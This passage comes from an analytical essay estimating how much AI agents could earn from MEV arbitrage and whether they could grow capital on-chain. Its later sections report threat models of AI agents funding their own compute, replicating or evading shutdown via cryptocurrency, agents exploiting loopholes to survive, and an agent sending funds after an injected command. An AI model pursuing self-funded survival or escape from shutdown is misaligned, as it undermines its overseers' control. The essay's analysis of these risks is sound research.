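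Rankings also change from test to test. In a live currency-trading experiment described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen again came first, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%.

If enough models enter a contest, at least one will usually make money by chance. If eight models each have a 20% chance of making money, at least one will do so 83% of the time. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests, according to Business Standard. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

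The largest of these tests took place on-chain. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which AI agents traded memecoins on Base for 21 days in February and March 2026. A second group of agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price without an expiry date, from June to August. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but the agents closed almost half of those at a loss. Selling automatically at a preset gain or loss would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. Memecoin prices swing widely enough that many positions would have reached a 3% gain by luck, so the agents may not have been good at choosing what to buy either.

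Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. A test of this size could have missed a small difference. An earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), lists failures found before launch. Some agents invented trading rules, misunderstood how the tokens worked or traded at regular intervals. Ye and colleagues' attacker exploits that last habit.

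The clearest measure of luck comes from *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), which simulated trading by six small and mid-sized models in three periods of the US stock market, with 91 runs in total. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run significantly beat the return explained by its exposure to the market and to common investment styles. In 2026, the best model averaged 8.1%, while a simple trend-following rule made 19.0%. Two of the models did about as well when Wang gave them news about the wrong companies.

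Wang's typical estimate of an agent's skill has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year when it is based on a year of daily returns. Detecting a real advantage of 5 points a year would therefore take about eight years, so a two-week contest is too short to detect it.

A better model may also matter less than the software around it. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which tested agents in live cryptocurrency and stock markets, found that the agent's design affected results more than the choice of model did.

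These tests are weak evidence about MEV. An atomic arbitrage bot doesn't forecast anything, because it can calculate its profit before it trades. None of the tests had a model write such a bot and run it against working searchers. Owners of successful bots would also have good reason to keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk of the investment firm NX1 Capital, quoted in Business Standard, expects that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while."

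### The case for a more capable AI

In Adadurov and colleagues' data, the top 1% of trades accounted for 68% of the extracted value. There were about 22,000 of these trades in a year, or 60 a day, averaging about $5,200 each. An AI that won one in a hundred of them would extract over $1.1 million a year before paying builders. It wouldn't have to be the fastest bot every day if some of these trades came from unusual events that nobody else had prepared for, like the huge liquidations on Liquity in 2021.

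An AI could also prepare for many more events than a person can. A team of two or three has to choose which exchanges and lenders to support, while an AI could write bots for hundreds at once. Wen and colleagues spent less than $60 on model fees. If each attempt cost $60 and only one in 50 led to a profitable bot, each success would cost an average of $3,000, which a single large trade could repay. Small markets could be worthwhile too. A programmer probably wouldn't spend a week on a group of pools that earns $20 a month, but an AI that did the job for $60 would recover the cost in three months.

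### The case against

Rivals copy successful trades, so an opportunity doesn't stay overlooked for long. An AI that reads code well makes copying easier because it can help rivals reconstruct a strategy from a few trades. When several bots are ready for the same trade, the fastest bot or the highest bidder wins, and reasoning no longer helps much.

Established searchers can rent the same models as a newcomer. They also have fast servers, records of past auctions and sometimes private deals, so a better model could help them more. Adadurov and colleagues' auction model shows what happens when bots become more alike. A trade's value to searcher i is

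vᵢ = exp(μ + σzᵢ), where zᵢ = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ.

Z stands for what all searchers can see, εᵢ for what sets searcher i apart, and ρ for how similar their valuations are. The researchers estimate σ at 2.524. If ρ is 0.5, the higher of two bots' valuations of a trade is typically 7.5 times the lower. If both bots use the same AI and ρ rises to 0.99, the ratio falls to 1.3. In an auction where the winner pays the loser's valuation, the winner would then keep 25% of the trade's value instead of 87%. The model exaggerates how much real bots differ, so both shares are probably too high, but the winner's share would shrink in the same way. Most of the value the better AI found would then go to builders and proposers.

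A company that kept its best model to itself would avoid this problem as long as its rivals had nothing as good. For everyone else, the advantage probably comes from being early. A newcomer with a strong model could do well in obscure markets for a while, but would have to keep finding new ones as rivals caught up.

### What would settle the question?

A direct test would give two AI models, one clearly more capable than the other, the same money, servers and market access, and have each build and maintain a bot that competes with working searchers. Profit would be measured after the costs of failed attempts, model fees and servers. If the stronger model's bot earned more, and kept doing so for months after rivals could use the same model, better reasoning would be a lasting advantage. If the extra profit disappeared once rivals had the model, the advantage would have come from having it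 first.

Comparing the bots' total profits would take a very large number of trades, because a few large ones dominate the results. The mean trade in Adadurov and colleagues' data is worth $76, with a standard deviation of $1,925, so each bot would need about 130,000 trades to detect a 20% difference in average value. It would be more practical to record every opportunity each bot finds, including those it fails to win, and count the trades worth over $1,000 that only one of them found. Researchers could make this comparison with past data, but they would need a live test to see how quickly rivals catch up.

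## Could an AI grow its capital on-chain?

An AI that ran MEV bots well could probably pay for its own computing, but it couldn't keep doubling its money that way. The price gaps and failing loans these bots exploit are limited in size and number, so beyond a fairly low point, extra capital earns almost nothing. In the markets with usable figures, all searchers together keep roughly $180 million to $400 million a year.

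### Why the profits don't compound

Capital compounds when its owner reinvests each profit and earns the same percentage on the larger sum. If K₀ is the starting capital and r the yearly return, the capital after t years is

K(t) = K₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ.

To keep growing its capital at the same rate, an AI with ten times the money has to make ten times the profit. Arbitrage between liquidity pools doesn't allow that. In the earlier example with pools A and B, the best trade was about 21,700 USDC and earned 470 USDC before gas and the builder payment. A bot with 217,000 USDC would also do best by spending 21,700. If it spent everything, it would lose about 30,750 USDC, because its own trades would push the two prices past each other.

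A bot that makes 470 USDC on one such trade a day earns about 172,000 USDC in a year, however much money it has. This limit is easy to overlook if the profit is treated as a 2.2% return on 21,700 USDC. Compounded daily, that return would turn the same sum into about 54 million USDC in a year.

If the available opportunities limit income to M dollars a year, capital grows in a straight line:

K(t) = K₀ + M × t.

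The table compares two traders who each start with $100,000 and earn $50,000 in the first year. One earns 50% a year on whatever it has, and the other can never earn more than $50,000 a year.

| After | 50% a year, reinvested | At most $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 years | $337,500 | $250,000 |
| 5 years | $759,000 | $350,000 |
| 10 years | $5,767,000 | $600,000 |

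In the tenth year, the first trader earns $1.9 million. The second still earns $50,000, which is only 9% of its capital. The second trader also recovers more slowly from a theft like the one that hit jaredfromsubway.eth. If each lost half its money after ten years, the first would need less than two years to earn it back and the second six.

Savings are least useful to an atomic arbitrage bot. It gets its money back within the same transaction and can use it again in the next block. It can also borrow the full 21,700 USDC with a flash loan for a fee of about 11 USDC, so saving up that amount would raise its income by only that fee per trade.

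Capital matters more in CEX-DEX arbitrage, where a bot needs its own money in two places. But even there, profit grows much more slowly than trading volume, as the figures from Wu and colleagues for August 2023 to March 2025 show:

| Searcher | Volume | Net profit | Net profit per $1,000 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $74.8bn | $24.3m | $0.32 |
| SCP | $63.5bn | $13.7m | $0.22 |
| Galio | $25.9bn | $5.4m | $0.21 |
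| Shen | $12.3bn | $11.8m | $0.96 |
| Lucian | $3.9bn | $7.0m | $1.79 |
| Maokai | $0.6bn | $3.3m | $5.61 |

Wintermute traded 19 times as much as Lucian but made 3.5 times the profit. A searcher trading billions has to use major tokens, where price gaps are narrow. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it leaves out what Wintermute's and SCP's own builders earned and probably overstates profits on lesser-known tokens.

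The size of the pools limits how far an agent can grow, but a model that ignores a trade's effect on the price can miss this limit. In the formula that Ye and colleagues use for arbitrage between blockchains, an AI agent indifferent to risk would trade an unlimited amount whenever it expected a higher price on the second chain. Their model does include fixed costs for gas and bridges, which shut out agents with very little money. An agent in this market would therefore need a minimum amount of capital to earn anything, and could then grow until it reached the limit set by the pools.

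### How much do all searchers keep?

The total that searchers keep is a ceiling on what an AI could earn by replacing them. For trades within Ethereum, there are two ways to estimate it from the data of Adadurov and colleagues for September 2024 to August 2025. The first applies the average builder payment for each kind of trade to the total extracted:

- Sandwiches: 5% of $66.5 million, or $3.3 million
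- Arbitrage: 33% of $52.6 million, or $17.4 million
- Backruns: 24% of $28.2 million, or $6.8 million
- Liquidations: 32% of $21.2 million, or $6.8 million

This leaves searchers about $34 million a year. The second method subtracts the $101.3 million that searchers actually paid from the $168.5 million they extracted, which leaves $67 million. The second method is better in principle, but pricing errors in the largest trades could inflate its result, so the true figure may lie between the two.

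The 19 searchers made a combined net profit of about $90 million from CEX-DEX arbitrage in 19 months, or $57 million a year. The table adds the other markets with net figures in earlier sections.

| Market | Net profit reported | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trades within Ethereum, Sept 2024 – Aug 2025 | $67m | $67m |
| CEX-DEX arbitrage on Ethereum, Aug 2023 – March 2025 | $90m | $57m |
| Sandwiches on Solana, July 2023 – June 2026 | $345m | $115m |
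| Arbitrage between blockchains, year to Aug 2024 | $8.65m | $9m |
| Arbitrage and liquidations on Base, Sept 2023 – July 2025 | 2,808 ETH (about $7m) | $4m |
| Arbitrage by two builders on BNB Chain, April 2025 – Feb 2026 | $2.2m | $2m |
| Total | | $254m |

The total could easily be too high or too low. It falls to about $180 million if we use $34 million for trades within Ethereum and Greenfield's assumption that CEX-DEX searchers keep only 10% of what they extract. Atomic arbitrage on Solana could raise it to nearly $400 million, but the $143 million reported for 2024 may include money that bots then paid as tips. The figures also cover different periods, several of which include the memecoin boom of 2024 and early 2025. Sandwich profits on Ethereum have since fallen sharply. The table leaves out Polygon, most rollups and any trades that researchers failed to recognize, and nearly all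 the figures are before staff and server costs.

Much of this money isn't open to a newcomer, because CEX-DEX arbitrage, sandwiches on Solana and the builders' trades on BNB Chain depend on exchange accounts or privileged access. Excluding these leaves about $80 million a year. Many searchers already compete for it, and on Ethereum a few of them take most of it.

### What would the money buy?

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that support themselves, gives a condition for breaking even. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when

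E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are inference (running the AI model), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. For an MEV bot, R must be revenue after the builder payment, or the agent would seem to break even while losing money.

Running a language model can be the largest of these costs. The blog samiopenlife, written in the voice of an AI agent, gives a budget of $30 a day for inference, or about $11,000 a year. After the average builder payment, a searcher keeps about 63 cents from the median trade on Ethereum, so an agent would need around 48 such trades a day to cover the $30.

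An AI might manage on much less. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had AI models run a coffee roaster in a simulated economy for 90 days. Model fees for the whole run averaged $42 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, $116 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $156 for Claude Opus 5.5. An MEV bot doesn't need a language model for each trade, so the AI might only have to work when the bot needs changes.

MEV profits are too small to pay for large-scale computing. At $3 an hour, renting one advanced AI chip for a year costs about $26,000. An AI that captured 1% of the $80 million open to newcomers could rent about 30 chips for a year. The combined profits of all the searchers in the table, $254 million, would pay for fewer than 10,000. xAI's Colossus data center had about 100,000 chips soon after it opened in 2024, and renting that many would cost about $2.6 billion a year.

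An AI couldn't get around the limit by making copies of itself either. Ten copies searching the same pools would find the same trades, and if they bid against each other, more of the profit would go to builders. Copies would help only if they searched in different places, and even then the total profit available wouldn't grow with the number of copies.

### Warnings about AI agents with wallets

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability. An AI can exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services, including the computing power it would need to copy itself. Banks can freeze accounts and reverse payments, but nobody can do this with ETH. Marino and Juels write that it may be nearly impossible to stop an AI from trading ordinary cryptocurrency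 and using the proceeds to buy computers for a cyberattack.

The argument is about whether anyone could stop the trading, not how much it would earn. In the main example, a person tells an AI agent to grow its cryptocurrency however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. Such fraud doesn't face the limit on arbitrage, because its income depends on how many people it can deceive.

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked at income more directly in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), and its leading example was also fraud. It estimated that AI agents with 5% of the market for business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into paying false invoices, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is about as much as all the searchers in the table keep. An AI willing to break the law would therefore have little reason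 to limit itself to MEV.

Marino and Juels acknowledge several objections. The companies that issue dollar tokens can freeze them, exchanges can demand identification when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and public records can make transactions easier to trace. They propose spending limits, wallets that require both a human's and the agent's signature, and tests of whether an AI can learn to use cryptocurrency without being given the tools. Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, which lists unstoppable autonomous agents as a possible danger but treats which threats are realistic as a research question.

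An agent with money can already spend some of it without a bank. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points out that Venice.ai sells the use of AI models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account. An agent can also run on sealed hardware, which hides its secret key even from the person who set it up. But somebody still has to keep the machine running, so *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* goes too far when it claims that no human can stop such an agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* similarly notes that if an agent depends on one host, shutting down that host can disable it regardless of how much money it has.

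### Agents that pay their own bills

Several people have tried to build agents that support themselves, but none of the accounts below comes with audited income.

The best-known example is Automaton, which Conway Research launched in February 2026. Its software regularly checks the agent's wallet, and the agent stops if it doesn't earn enough to keep running, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site. Its components already existed, including wallets for agents and x402, a standard that lets websites charge software small amounts. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) lists the ways Automaton was supposed to earn money, including selling products, betting on prediction markets, registering domain names and cold-calling businesses, but not arbitrage.

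Its creator, Sigil Wen, claimed that thousands of agents were already running on their own, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an interview summary. He also described agents using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue. The summary gives no figure for what the agents earned, and their spending alone doesn't show that they made a profit.

COAI, a group that tests AI systems for safety problems, criticized the project for relying on the agent to audit itself. It also argued that an agent whose survival depends on its income has a reason to exploit loopholes in its rules. The limit on MEV could make this incentive stronger, since an agent that can't earn enough from honest trading might turn to something more profitable.

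The most detailed accounts come from blogs that present themselves as written by agents. samiopenlife reports spending $2,370 in 79 days and earning $50, about 2% of its costs. It tried writing for technology websites and bidding for jobs on marketplaces for AI agents. One website suspended its account, one marketplace rejected every bid, and another never led to any work. All five of its sources of income failed within the first 40 days.

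In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis reports that an agent called Fortune Cat ran for over 230 hours on Conway's servers and paid for them in USDC. That is less than ten days, and paying bills from a wallet doesn't prove that the agent earned the money in it. If the agent published its address and identified its first deposits, anyone could check a claim of earnings against the payments on the blockchain, although a gift from the owner could still look like a sale.

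Other agents raise money by issuing tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, launch tokens to fund themselves, and create successor agents. Some survived and others died out. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent that promoted GOAT, a joke token in its wallet, and saw its holding rise to over $1 million. In both cases the money depends on demand for the token, so it can grow much faster than arbitrage income and disappear just as quickly.

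Agents also lose money in ways that a simple trading program wouldn't. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 and sent $450,000 worth of tokens by mistake. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ETH to an attacker who had slipped it a false command. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. An agent that makes a few hundred dollars a week from trading can't afford many such mistakes.

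AI agents mostly spend very small amounts on blockchains. Ye and colleagues report that agents had made over 140 million on-chain payments by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, or an average of about 31 cents. These are payments between buyers and sellers, so they don't show how many agents made a profit.

### How an AI could still get ahead

A small agent that costs $30 a day to run doesn't need to grow its capital if it can earn about one part in 7,000 of the $80 million open to newcomers. The average MEV bot in the study of 2,052 bots on Ethereum earned just under $20,000 over its life, enough to run such an agent for almost two years. Many of those bots probably earned far less, but an agent with low costs could keep searching for a long time in markets too small to interest professionals.

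An AI agent might also get lucky. The bot that exploited the dogwifhat purchase on Solana made $1.79 million from one trade, enough to pay $30 a day for over 160 years. Such a windfall wouldn't make the next arbitrage any larger, but the agent could, like any ordinary investor, put the money into an investment whose returns grow with the amount invested. At 5% a year, $1.79 million would earn about $90,000 in the first year and grow to $2.9 million in ten years if the agent reinvested everything.

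The limit on earnings could rise. If on-chain trading grew tenfold, there would be more and larger price gaps, and a new kind of exchange or lender can create opportunities that existing bots aren't built to exploit. An AI that kept finding these first would earn more each year, but the growth would come from new trades rather than from putting more capital into old ones.

Trading profits could also pay for a business whose sales grow as it spends more, such as a software company. An AI that could write the software itself could do a lot with even $100,000. The ceiling on MEV would then matter only at the start, and later growth would depend on whether the AI could run the business. In *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average net income of nearly $16,000 over 90 simulated days, for $42 in model fees. The customers and income in that test were simulated, however, and samiopenlife made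 $50 from real customers.
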